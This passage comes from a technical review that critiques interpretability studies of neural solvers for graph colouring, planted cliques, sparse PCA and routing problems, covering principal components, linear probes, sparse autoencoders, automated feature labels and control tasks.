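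Lemos and colleagues trained GNN-GCP on 65,536 graphs with 40 to 60 vertices, in pairs that differed by a single edge. That edge made one graph in each pair uncolourable with the given number of colours, which ranged from three to seven. The only label was whether the graph could be coloured, and the network reached 82% accuracy.

The network is much worse at producing colourings. Lemos and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the final vertex embeddings into as many groups as there were colours. This gave a legal colouring for only 3 of 1,024 graphs that the network had correctly classified as colourable. Shoham and colleagues used only three colours and checked for a legal colouring after each of up to 150 rounds. They found one for about 5% of colourable graphs. They blame the network's poor results outside its training conditions on a small training set of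 4,096 graphs, but 4,096 is the size of the original test set.

The design of the network offers another explanation, which neither paper mentions. Every vertex receives the same sum of messages from the colours, so only the graph, not the random colour embeddings, can make one vertex differ from another. Two vertices whose only neighbour is each other receive identical messages in every round, so their embeddings stay identical and any clustering gives them the same colour, which is a conflict. A random graph with 1,000 vertices and density 1 has about 18 such pairs on average, so this read-out rule has almost no chance of colouring it, even though the graph is very easy to colour by hand.

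### The triangle

Shoham and colleagues collected 100 successful runs and 100 failed ones. Half of each set used random graphs with 45 to 1,000 vertices and densities from 1 to 4.5. The other half used planted instances, in which the vertices fall into three equal groups and edges run only between groups. The team meant to keep the random graphs below the threshold but mistakenly treated 4.69 as a density. Random graphs with densities of 3 or more almost never have a legal colouring, so some of the failed runs may have been on graphs without one. The researchers computed PC1 and PC2 separately for each graph and round, so the shapes of the plots can be compared across graphs but the directions can't. The NeuroSAT study used one pair of directions for a whole dataset.

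In all 100 successful runs, the points formed three arms that spread from a common centre and fitted inside a triangle, with one colour at each corner. No failed run showed this shape. In one plot, Shoham and colleagues marked three vertices with eight neighbours each but with support 4, 1 and 0. The vertex with support 4 lay closest to a corner, and the other two lay near the middle. The shape resembles the ideal solution of a semidefinite program, a relaxation that represents each vertex by a vector.

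The triangle is partly a consequence of how the researchers defined success. They counted a run as successful if k-means produced a legal colouring from its embeddings. K-means places three centres and assigns each point to the nearest one, so this definition favours runs with three distinct groups. Three centres always form a triangle unless they fall on a line. If the groups are far apart compared with their width, most of the variance lies in the plane of that triangle, so PC1 and PC2 will show it. The definition also counts a run as failed if its embeddings contain a legal colouring in a form that k-means cannot recover.

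The definition doesn't guarantee every part of the result. K-means will divide even a shapeless cloud into three, and the groups could vary more in some other direction than they do between centres. Chance doesn't explain the colourings either. On the smallest and sparsest graph in the set, which has 45 vertices and 45 edges, random colours would avoid every conflict only about once in 84 million attempts. K-means also doesn't force vertices with high support towards the corners, but the plot shows only three chosen vertices. Planted graphs would allow a cleaner test, because the researchers know the three groups in advance and could measure how far apart they lie without clustering. The study does not include this measurement.

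In *Contrastive Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Graph Coloring*, Le, Zhao and Weber (2026) later trained a network on graphs with known colourings. Their loss pulls the embeddings of same-coloured vertices towards one line through the origin and pushes those of neighbouring vertices towards perpendicular lines. They proved that the loss reaches its minimum exactly when the embeddings have this arrangement. With three colours, points one unit along three perpendicular axes form an equilateral triangle, so a plot of PC1 and PC2 should show a triangle here too. By contrast, GNN-GCP's loss contains no information about which vertices share a colour, so the notable result is that its embeddings sometimes separate the colours at all, and the triangle adds little to that.

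### Distance between neighbours

Shoham and colleagues also define a vertex's confidence as the average distance between its embedding and those of its neighbours:

conf(v) = (1 / |N(v)|) × Σ ‖x_v − x_u‖, summed over all u in N(v)

Here N(v) is the set of v's neighbours and x_v is v's embedding. They compared confidence with support using rank correlation, which is 1 when both rank the vertices in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They also counted the conflicts among edges whose two ends both had low confidence and support (below the 20th percentile) or both had high confidence and support (above the 70th). The values are averages over runs and, except in the last row, over rounds.

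| Measure | All, failed | All, successful | Density below 2.5, failed | Density below 2.5, successful | Density 2.5 to 5, failed | Density 2.5 to 5, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts on low-confidence edges | 93% | 82% | 99% | 66% | 94% | 93% |
| Conflicts on high-confidence edges | 38% | 26% | 44% | 32% | 31% | 24% |
| Correlation of support and confidence | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
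| Correlation of round number and mean distance | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Much of the gap in conflict rates between low-confidence and high-confidence edges comes from the definitions. Low confidence means that a vertex lies close to its neighbours, and k-means gives nearby points the same colour, so low-confidence neighbours will usually conflict whatever the network is doing. Random colours would put a conflict on about a third of all edges. The high-confidence edges do slightly better than that in successful runs (26%) and slightly worse in failed ones (38%).

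The correlation between support and confidence is higher in failed runs than in successful ones, which counts against the claim that support drives the solution. Shoham and colleagues suggest that the triangle restricts how the embeddings can move, while the embeddings in failed runs use more dimensions and so can reflect support more freely. They conclude that success depends on fitting the information into the triangle, from which k-means can extract a colouring.

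A simpler explanation for the higher correlation in failed runs is that they have more conflicts, which can make confidence and support rise together even if the network does not represent support. Suppose every vertex sits exactly at the corner for its colour on a triangle with sides of length 1. The distance to a neighbour is then 1 if the colours differ and 0 if they match, so confidence is the share of neighbours with a different colour. In a legal colouring that share is 1 for every vertex, so confidence does not vary with support. In an illegal colouring, a vertex with eight neighbours, four of its own colour and two of each other colour, has confidence 0.5 and support 2, while one with four neighbours in each of the other colours has confidence 1 and support 4.

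The comparison also mixes different kinds of graph. At a success rate of 5%, 100 successes would take about 2,000 colourable graphs, and the study does not give the sizes and densities of the graphs that were solved. The correlation for successful runs is 0.88 in both density groups but 0.84 overall, so the graphs with density 5 or more, almost all of them planted, must have averaged less. Degree may also account for part of the correlation, because vertices with more neighbours tend to have more support.

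In the NeuroSAT study, a poorer match with support in failed runs served as evidence that the network needs support. In this study the match is better in failed runs, but the researchers still regard support as the main concept. Neither result is strong evidence for a hypothesis that fits both.

Shoham and colleagues also say that the network first settles the vertices with high support and then fits the others around them. Averages over all rounds can't show that order. The growing distance between neighbours is also hard to interpret without the distance between non-neighbouring vertices, since all the embeddings may be spreading out.

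### Planted cliques and the scattering network

A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair shares an edge, and the maximum clique problem is to find the largest one. Shoham, Haber and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Learning to Rank* on planted instances. They chose *k* of *n* vertices, joined them all to one another, and then joined each remaining pair with probability one half.

Planting a clique raises the degree (number of neighbours) of its members. In a graph with 1,000 vertices, a vertex outside the clique has about 500 neighbours, with a standard deviation of about 16. A member of a clique of size *k* has (*k* − 1)/2 more on average, which is about 30 for a clique of 62 and fewer than 10 for a clique of 20. Shoham and colleagues used two simple methods to sort the problems by difficulty. When the clique had 62 or more vertices, picking vertices in order of degree found it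 at least 90% of the time. Cliques of 36 to 61 vertices required a slower method that repeatedly removes the vertex of lowest degree. Neither method was reliable below 36. A random graph of this size has cliques of about 15 vertices even without a planted one.

The main network in the study comes from Min, Perlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Can Hybrid Geometric Scattering Networks Help Solve the Maximum Clique Problem?*. Its basic operation is an averaging step with the matrix

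P = ½ (I + W D⁻¹)

where I is the identity matrix, W has a 1 for each pair of vertices with an edge and 0 elsewhere, and D has the vertices' degrees on its diagonal. Each vertex keeps half its value, and half of each neighbour's value, divided by that neighbour's degree, is added to it. The network applies P repeatedly and takes differences between the results, such as P − P² and P² − P⁴. These compare the average over a small neighbourhood with the average over a larger one. Each vertex weights these differences, along with some plain averages, to form its next embedding. The final layer gives each vertex a score *p* between 0 and 1 for belonging to the clique.

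Training uses no solutions. The loss is

L(p) = −pᵀWp + β pᵀW̄p

where W̄ has a 1 for each pair of vertices without an edge. The first term rewards high scores on pairs of vertices that share an edge, and the second penalises them on pairs that do not. The first term alone favours vertices with many neighbours.

### Degree along PC1

The first principal component (PC1) accounted for more than 95% of the variance in this network's embeddings. On the synthetic graphs, its rank correlation with vertex degree was 1.0 at every level of difficulty, after both the first and the last of the four layers. On six collections of real graphs, including Facebook and Twitter networks, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.94. The network's final scores correlated with PC1 at 0.98 to 1.0. Shoham and colleagues conclude that these networks consistently learn to rank vertices by degree. They report the same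 trends for a second network, the one introduced in *Erdos Goes Neural* (Karalias and Loukas, 2020).

The link between PC1 and the scores is better evidence than the NeuroSAT study had, because it connects the component to the network's output. A perfect ranking by degree is not enough to find the clique, though. On the hardest synthetic graphs the correlation was still 1.0, but the cliques the network found averaged 55% of the planted size. In the Facebook graphs, 26% of the clique's vertices fell in the lowest quarter of PC1 values, about the same as the 24% of other vertices. (A read-out rule that removes low-scoring vertices one at a time did much better on several of these datasets.)

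### What one averaging step produces

Shoham and colleagues do not report results for an untrained network. A short calculation, which is not in either paper, suggests that it might show the same correlation. Suppose every vertex starts with the value 1. After one averaging step, vertex *i* has the value

½ (1 + Σ 1/d_j), summed over the neighbours j of i

where d_j is the degree of neighbour *j*. If all the neighbours have about the mean degree, the sum is close to the degree of *i* divided by the mean degree.

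If a triangle has corners a, b and c, and a fourth vertex d is attached only to a, the degrees are 3, 2, 2 and 1. After one step, a has the value ½(1 + ½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, b and c each have 0.92, and d has 0.67. The values are in the same order as the degrees, without any training.

The match is much closer in a large random graph. With 1,000 vertices and edge probability one half, the neighbours' degrees differ from 500 by only about 3%, and these differences nearly cancel when averaged over 500 neighbours. They change the sum by less than one additional neighbour would, while degrees vary by about 16 from vertex to vertex. The rank correlation with degree should therefore be about 0.999, which rounds to the reported 1.0. The differences between averages are also nearly linear in degree. Layers with random weights would usually preserve or reverse this order, because the values are so close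 together that most functions are nearly linear over that range.

Real graphs are less uniform, so a vertex with fewer neighbours can get a higher sum. Ten neighbours of degree 100 give a sum of 0.1, while two neighbours of degree 2 give a sum of 1. An untrained network should therefore track degree less closely on real graphs, as the trained one does.

The calculation depends on every vertex starting with the same value. Min and colleagues gave their network three numbers for each vertex: the logarithm of its degree, its clustering coefficient (the share of its pairs of neighbours that share an edge) and its eccentricity (its distance to the farthest vertex). Shoham and colleagues left these inputs out because a network that receives degree could just pass it on, but they do not say what they used instead. Random numbers would add noise that a single layer could hardly remove, so a correlation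 of 1.0 after one layer suggests that the starting values were equal. The original network by Karalias and Loukas receives only the graph and a mark on one random vertex, so all the other vertices start with the same value.

Shoham and colleagues got comparable performance from a single layer, and the choice of training graphs made almost no difference to their results. We would expect both findings if the ranking came mainly from the averaging step. Training would still have to determine whether a high degree leads to a high score or a low one, much as it may have determined only the direction of the majority vote in NeuroSAT.

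*Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) provides evidence about degree from solvers' choices rather than their embeddings. It studies the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. Wu and colleagues turned each solver's answer into a sequence of choices and compared it with a greedy rule that always takes the vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours. LTFT, a learned solver that adds one vertex at a time, behaved much like the greedy rule. On random graphs with 1,000 vertices and an average degree of 100, LTFT's sets averaged 60.9 vertices, compared with 60.6 for the greedy rule. Another learned solver, LwD, averaged 63.9, so ranking by degree does not describe every network for such problems.

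### Row sums in sparse principal component analysis

Shoham and colleagues also tested the clique network on sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem that involves finding a direction of large variance that depends on only a few of a dataset's variables. Their test data had 1,000 variables and 1,000 samples, and consisted of random noise plus one hidden direction involving *k* variables. The network had to identify those variables. It received the covariance matrix instead of the table of edges, so a variable's row sum took the place of a vertex's degree.

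PC1 again lined up with the row sums. A network trained only on clique problems, combined with the rule that removes low-scoring items, identified the hidden variables about as well as covariance thresholding, a leading method for this task. A network trained on the statistical problem also worked on cliques. Shoham and colleagues take this as evidence that the network learned a general principle of ranking by row sums.

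The averaging step may again be a simpler explanation. When the starting values are equal, it produces something close to a row sum for any non-negative matrix, so the same quantity would appear in both problems without any learning. The transfer does show that ranking by this quantity is useful in both problems.

The paper also does not say whether the signs of the covariances were removed before each row was summed. The hidden direction gives its variables positive and negative weights at random, so their covariances largely cancel in a plain sum. With 25 hidden variables, the hidden direction typically changes a plain row sum by about 0.2, while noise varies it by about 1. Plain row sums would therefore be almost useless for finding the variables, but sums of absolute values would carry a usable signal.

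### Rules over the inputs

In *ARM-Explainer*, Sharman and Hassini (2025) explained the clique predictions of the same scattering network without looking at its embeddings. They kept the original inputs, including the logarithm of degree, and trained the network separately on Twitter graphs and on the larger, denser BHOSLIB and DIMACS benchmark graphs. Within each graph, they divided every input and the predicted clique probability into fifths. A data-mining algorithm then searched for rules linking the inputs to the probability, such as "vertices in the top fifth for degree tend to be in the top fifth for probability".

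That rule held only weakly on the Twitter graphs, where 28% of the vertices in the top fifth by degree were also in the top fifth by probability, compared with the 20% expected by chance. On the benchmark graphs, the relationship was reversed: 50% of the vertices in the lowest fifth by degree were in the top fifth by probability, and 50% of those in the top fifth by degree were in the lowest fifth by probability.

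These results do not fit easily with a general tendency to rank vertices by degree. In the clique study, PC1 had a correlation of about 0.9 with degree on Twitter graphs and 0.99 with the scores. Correlations that high would put well over half of the highest-degree vertices in the top fifth by probability. Sharman and Hassini found about half that share in a network of the same design that received degree as a direct input. The two networks had different inputs and training graphs, and either could explain the gap.

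The reversal also shows a limit of inspecting embeddings alone. Because the sign of PC1 is arbitrary, a network that prefers low-degree vertices could have the same perfect correlation between PC1 and degree as one that prefers high-degree vertices. Rules that connect inputs to outputs can tell these cases apart, but they cover only the quantities researchers supply as inputs, and they don't show how the network computes its answer.

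Sharman and Hassini then gave the network more inputs, nine in total on the benchmark graphs. The strongest rule for high probability now used how much the degrees of a vertex's neighbours varied, instead of the vertex's own degree. The two measures have a correlation of only 0.04. The median size of the largest clique found rose from 29.5 to 36, and the result improved on 28 of the 34 test graphs. On the Twitter graphs, the number of triangles a vertex belongs to replaced degree in the strongest rule, but the two have a correlation of 0.98, and the average clique grew by only 3.7%.

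## Probes and sparse autoencoders in route-planning networks

Principal components show only the directions along which embeddings vary most, and a researcher still has to recognise the pattern. Two 2025 studies of route-planning networks used other tools. One trained small models to predict chosen quantities from the embeddings. The other trained a second network to split each embedding into many parts, which the researchers then named by looking at plots.

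### The routing problems and three solvers

In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), a salesman must visit each of *n* cities once and return to the start by the shortest route. If c(i, j) is the distance from city i to city j, the task is to find the order π₀, π₁, ..., πₙ₋₁ that minimises

c(π₀, π₁) + c(π₁, π₂) + ... + c(πₙ₋₂, πₙ₋₁) + c(πₙ₋₁, π₀)

Twenty cities allow 19!/2 different tours, or about 61 quadrillion. Researchers usually train and test solvers on cities at random points in a square.

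The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds deliveries by a vehicle that holds at most Q units. Each customer has a demand, and the vehicle returns to a depot to reload. A solution is a set of routes that start and end at the depot. Every customer is on exactly one route, and the demands on a route add up to at most Q. The aim is again to minimise the total distance.

The three solvers are transformers, networks built from attention layers. An attention layer updates each city's embedding with a weighted mixture of all the cities' embeddings, and it computes the weights from those embeddings. This is message passing on a graph that connects every pair of cities. In each solver, an encoder processes the whole map once, and a decoder then builds the tour one city at a time.

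| Solver | Encoder | Decoder | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM (Attention Model) | 3 layers | 1 light step, leaves city embeddings unchanged | Reinforcement learning from tour length |
| POMO | 6 layers | 1 light step, leaves city embeddings unchanged | Reinforcement learning, many starting cities per map |
| LEHD | 1 layer | 6 layers, recomputes city embeddings at every step | Examples of solved tours |

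Each solver represents a city as an embedding of 128 numbers. The decoders of AM and POMO combine the embeddings of the start and current cities with the average embedding of all cities, then score each unvisited city by how well its embedding matches the combination. LEHD passes the embeddings of the start, current and unvisited cities through six decoder layers, and a linear layer turns each final embedding into a score. LEHD's embeddings therefore change as the tour progresses, whereas those in AM and POMO are fixed before it begins.

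### Four probing tasks

A probe tests a label that the researcher chooses in advance. In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (2025), Zhang, Cao and colleagues designed four tasks for linear probes. Each probe received the embeddings of two cities, joined into one list of 256 numbers. They scored it on problems it had not trained on. They generated 10,000 random problems of each size, mainly 20 and 100 cities.

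- **Distance (TSP).** The probe predicts the straight-line distance between the current city and a randomly chosen unvisited one.
- **Non-greedy choice (TSP).** The probe decides whether a link belongs to the optimal tour. To make the labels, the researchers solved each map exactly with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. They then ran a greedy rule, which always goes to the nearest unvisited city, from every starting city and kept its best tour. Where that tour departs from the optimal one, the optimal link gives a "yes" example and the greedy link a "no". A map can have several optimal tours, so they solved it again with the greedy link forced and again with the optimal link forbidden, and confirmed that each change made the best tour longer.
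- **Combined demand (CVRP).** The probe predicts the sum of two customers' demands.
- **Shared route (CVRP).** The probe decides whether two customers are on the same route in a near-optimal solution from HGS, a strong conventional heuristic.

Attention compares embeddings by multiplying them, so an additive probe could miss information that a solver can use. The researchers therefore repeated the tasks with interaction terms, the 128 products of matching entries in hᵢ and hⱼ. The table gives the results for 20 cities. R² is the share of the variation in distance that the probe explains. AUC is the probability that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5.

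| Embedding | Distance, R² | Distance with products, R² | Non-greedy choice, AUC | Non-greedy choice with products, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (AM) | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| AM, last encoder layer | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| POMO, last encoder layer | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| LEHD, last decoder layer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The initial embedding is a linear function of a city's two coordinates, so it serves as the raw-input baseline.

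### Distance

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all three networks learn to represent distance in a form that a linear model can extract. For AM and POMO, most of the scores follow from the geometry of the square. If p and q are the positions of two cities measured from its centre, their squared distance is

|p|² + |q|² − 2 p·q

Each of the first two terms involves one city, and the last is a sum of products. For random cities in a square, the single-city terms account for 2/7 (0.29) of the variation in squared distance and the products for 5/7 (0.71). The probe with products scored 0.71 on the initial embeddings, although they contain only coordinates.

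A probe without products can only add one contribution from each city, which limits it to a share of roughly 2/7, or about 0.29. AM's 0.25 and POMO's 0.20 are close to that limit. Such a probe mostly uses the fact that a city near the edge is, on average, farther from the others.

A probe that uses products of two cities' embeddings can compute the squared distance between the cities if each embedding contains |p|² as well as the city's coordinates p. A straight line fitted to the squared distance then explains about 94% of the variation in distance, close to the 93% for AM. Since |p|² is a nonlinear function of a city's own coordinates, an untrained encoder might also produce it. The study gives no results for untrained versions of the three solvers.

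LEHD's R² of 0.94 without products is different, because an additive probe can reach it only if one embedding already contains information about both cities. The decoder mixes the current city into every candidate's embedding, which makes this possible. A probe for the distance between two candidates, neither of them the current city, reached an R² of only 0.09 in the last layer. LEHD's embeddings therefore contain the distance from the current city, and "distance between cities" would be too broad a label.

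Distance becomes harder to extract in later layers, while the non-greedy choice becomes easier to extract. On 100-city maps with products, R² for distance fell from 0.99 in POMO's first layer to 0.90 in its last, and AUC for the non-greedy choice rose from 0.71 to 0.80. R² also fell and AUC also rose in AM and LEHD.

### Choosing a city other than the nearest

The researchers describe the second task as a test of whether networks avoid short-sighted decisions. A probe given only distance predicts weakly, with an AUC close to 0.5 in the main text but 0.64 in the appendix. The appendix figure is the fairer baseline for AM's 0.76 and LEHD's 0.86.

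However, the labels contain a stronger cue. At the first step where the greedy and optimal tours differ, both have visited the same cities, and the greedy tour goes to the nearest unvisited city, so the optimal tour must go to one further away. If the examples come from that step, as the description suggests, the answer is "yes" exactly when the candidate is not the nearest unvisited city. A probe could score well by detecting the nearest city and answering "no" for it and "yes" otherwise, with no information about good tours. Distance alone scores only 0.64 because the nearest city on one map can be further away than the second nearest on another, but an embedding that reflects local spacing could remove that difficulty. Examples where the nearest city is the right choice would show whether the probe uses this shortcut or recognizes good tours, but the dataset has none.

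In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) probed for moves several steps ahead. To deal with a related problem, they also tested the probes on cases where LEHD passed over the nearest city.

LEHD's score is also unsurprising because the network was trained on solved tours to pick the next city, which is almost the same as the probe's task. Its last layer also feeds a linear scoring rule, so a linear probe there does much the same job as the network's own output layer. Training on solutions is not the whole explanation, though, because a version of POMO trained that way scored 0.76 without products, the same as the standard version.

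### Demand and shared routes

For combined demand, R² was 1.00 on the initial embeddings, because each customer's demand is one of the inputs. In the last layers it was 0.95 for AM and 0.90 for LEHD on 20-customer problems. Using the products alone, it dropped to 0.35 for AM and 0.72 for LEHD, and for POMO on 100 customers it was 0.13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks may lose information about whether a customer still fits on the vehicle, leaving the program to block customers that do not. But whether a customer fits depends on the load already committed to the route, and the probe covers only two customers' demands. A low score for products also shows only that demand is not available in that form.

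Probes for whether two customers share a route had an AUC of 0.50 on initial embeddings and 0.84 for both AM and LEHD. With products, AM reached 0.91 and LEHD 0.87. AM has the best probing results but, as the researchers acknowledge, is not the best CVRP solver, so a better probe score does not imply better routes. They also showed that distance alone does not help on this task. They did not test direction from the depot, which is a more natural baseline because good routes tend to fan out, so customers in the same direction often share one.

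### Coefficient significance probing

A linear probe has one coefficient for each of its 256 inputs. Coefficient significance probing (CS-probing) ranks the inputs by the size of their coefficients and tests whether each coefficient differs from zero by more than chance would explain. With so many tests, some coefficients would look significant by chance, so Zhang and colleagues applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%.

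In LEHD, dimension 31 of the candidate city's embedding had the largest coefficient in both TSP tasks. The second largest was dimension 69 for distance and dimension 97 for the non-greedy choice. The same dimensions had the largest coefficients when a LEHD network trained on 20 cities ran on 100. In AM and POMO, most of the leading dimensions changed at 100 cities, although several stayed the same at 21. The researchers take this reuse as direct evidence of why LEHD handles larger problems better, but the three networks also differ in design and training.

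They then tested the dimensions in the solver using the standard measure, the optimality gap, which is how much longer a tour is than the best one. On 100-city maps, LEHD's gap was 0.57% with all 128 numbers in its final embeddings and 0.65% with only dimensions 31 and 97. Setting just those two to zero raised the gap to 60%. Setting only 31 to zero gave 0.90%, and only 97 gave 1.80%, so each partly makes up for the loss of the other. When the solver kept only dimensions 21 and 123, a pair chosen without the probe, the gap was 184%.

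Askari and colleagues class this study as mainly correlational, but its zeroing test shows that LEHD's choices depend on these two dimensions. The test does not show that "distance" or "avoiding short-sighted choices" is the right name for them. LEHD scores each city with one weighted sum of the city's final embedding, so everything that affects the choice at that point lies along a single direction, and two dimensions may be enough to represent it. Dimension 31 leads in both tasks, so the method does not assign it to one label over the other. Keeping dimensions 32 and 97 also worked well, with a gap of 0.75%, so dimension 31 is not essential.

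A coefficient's size is a poor guide to its input's importance unless all the inputs have similar scales. LEHD's embeddings have strong values, often in the tens, in fewer than 20 dimensions. Dimension 126 had the largest coefficient among the other dimensions, but setting it to zero only changed the gap from 0.57% to 0.60%. Because the strong values were concentrated in so few dimensions, the researchers also made a small change to LEHD's training code.

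### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts a researcher chooses to test for, so Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, wanted to get a list of candidate concepts from the network itself. They used reinforcement learning to train a solver with AM's design on 100-city maps until its tours were about 1% longer than optimal. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's output embeddings.

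A sparse autoencoder rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If x is a city's embedding, the steps are

z = x W_encᵀ + b

z_sparse = TopK(z)

x̂ = z_sparse W_dec + b_dec

The matrix W_enc turns the embedding into one number for each dictionary entry, and b shifts those numbers. TopK keeps the *k* largest and sets the others to zero. (The paper writes this step as ReLU(z − τ), where τ is the *k*-th largest value. Read literally, this formula also subtracts τ from the numbers it keeps, unlike the usual TopK.) The matrix W_dec then rebuilds the embedding from the numbers that were kept. Training minimizes the difference between x̂ and x and penalizes the size of the numbers in z. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and its number for a given city is its activation.

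The researchers ran the solver on 100,000 random maps of the kind it had trained on and recorded the embeddings. They trained 24 autoencoders on these embeddings, one for each combination of dictionary size (1, 4 or 16 times the embedding size), share of entries active at once (1% or 10%) and penalty (0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1). They chose a dictionary 4 times the embedding size, with 10% of entries active and a penalty of 0.001. If the embeddings have 128 numbers, as in AM, this dictionary would have 512 features, with about 51 active per city.

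They chose the autoencoder by its reconstruction error and by how interpretable its features looked. Because they selected it partly for features that people can name, finding such features is weaker evidence about the solver. They acknowledge that the selection needs a more systematic method.

The chosen autoencoder rebuilt the embeddings almost perfectly, but this does not establish that its features are the ones the solver uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the true features of artificial embeddings, each the sum of a few of 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the TopK type, which Narad and colleagues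 used, recovered 43%.

### Boundary, cluster and separator features

To name a feature, Narad and colleagues overlaid ten 100-city maps in one plot. Each city's colour showed the feature's activation, and its marker shape showed which map it came from. They looked for patterns in these plots and found three recurring types of feature. Boundary features respond to cities on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around all the cities. Cluster features respond to cities in crowded areas. Separator features divide the map along a straight or curved line.

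Overlay plots support some of these names better than others. All ten maps fill the same square, so a feature that depends only on a city's position will form a clear pattern in the plot. A feature that increases towards the edge of the square will look like a boundary feature, and one that increases from left to right may look like a separator. On a random map of 100 cities, about 36 lie within a tenth of the square's width from an edge, but only about 12 are on the convex hull. Comparing the activations of hull cities with those of other cities near the edge would show whether a "boundary" feature follows the hull or the edge of the square. The paper does not report this comparison or how many features fit each type.

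Crowded areas fall in different places on different maps, so a cluster feature cannot come from position alone. The embedding has to combine information from several cities. If "cluster" is an accurate name for the feature, it represents something the encoder computed from the map as a whole.

Narad and colleagues call their study "deliberately exploratory" and "primarily correlational". They concede that the plots do not show that any feature causes the solver to choose a city or shortens its tours. Most of the analysis covers one network, one map size and one distribution of cities. The features could also depend on the autoencoder's settings and random seed, on how the solver was trained, or on patterns in the data. The researchers plan to intervene on the features and compare them with those found by simpler methods, such as principal component analysis.

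### Labels written by language models

Both kinds of study depend on a person to name the concept. With a probe, the researcher chooses the label first, so the result can contradict it. With an autoencoder, the researcher chooses the name after seeing the plot, so it usually fits the examples that suggested it and can only be tested on new ones. But the researcher might find something that nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that autoencoders are most useful for this kind of discovery. They cite an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no tasks in which classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers built directly on a language model's embeddings.

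Large dictionaries have too many features for people to name, so many researchers leave the naming to a language model. The model receives texts on which a feature is strongly active and others on which it is not, and writes a short description of the difference. The same or another model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in further texts, and the accuracy of those predictions is the description's score. Neither study of routing networks used this method. Researchers have also used automatic descriptions for the units of vision networks, but the tests described below all used language models.

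*DECODE* (2026) describes such models as prone to unfaithful explanations, so researchers score the labels. But the scores can be misleading too. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small, a language model with a public collection of labelled features. In these tests, a language model is given a passage with some words marked and judges whether those words fit the label. A rule that ignored the label and checked only whether the centre word was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. The stored tests did not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. With randomly placed marks in the "no" examples, the rule still scored 0.880.

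The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the centre word in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen also scored labels on ordinary passages without that cue. One scoring model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the real labels and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among features. Shuffling is a simple control that would also work for names people give features by eye.

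A label can describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that people had labelled in the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% shared theirs with another feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. The usual scores do not detect this, because a description that fits all 101 predicts each of them equally well. McCann proposes testing whether a label distinguishes the texts that activate its feature from those that activate a similar one. The three names for TSP features have the same problem, because if dozens of features are "boundary" features, the name does not show what each one adds.

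*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a similar check in its scoring. Two language models write descriptions of features and test each other's descriptions. The harder test uses passages where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the embeddings. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this on ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random part-of-speech tag and trained a probe to predict it, which the probe could do well by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

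A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the second probe did so well on random tags, its accuracy on real tags could come almost entirely from memorisation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends selectivity as a check on probes. Newer controls test for a specific shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict a success rate that depended on a state's position in a language model's reasoning, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same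 position. In the main results, all 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUC on one model and 0.26 on another.

A probe's high score on a control task may not be due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74% on random tags, although other evidence suggested it was highly selective. The embeddings may have contributed to that score, for example by making words easy to recognise.

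Cities do not recur from map to map as words do in texts, so the original method needs adapting. One option is to divide the square into cells and give each pair of cells a fixed random "distance", which a probe could learn only by identifying the cells and memorising the numbers. Zhang and colleagues ran a looser check on MatNet, a solver for TSPs in which the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. When they replaced the true distances with random ones, R² fell to −0.02. This was certain whatever the probe's capacity to memorise, because no probe can predict fresh random numbers on new examples. In a more informative check, they swapped each distance with the one for the return trip. R² fell from about 0.5 to 0.25, so the embeddings contain some information about direction.

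Memorising is probably the smaller risk for these linear probes, because they have a few hundred coefficients and thousands of training examples. The distance results suggest a larger risk, which is that a probe succeeds because the quantity is easy to compute from the inputs. Checking for this requires comparisons with probes trained on raw inputs and on untrained networks.

### Untrained networks as a baseline for features

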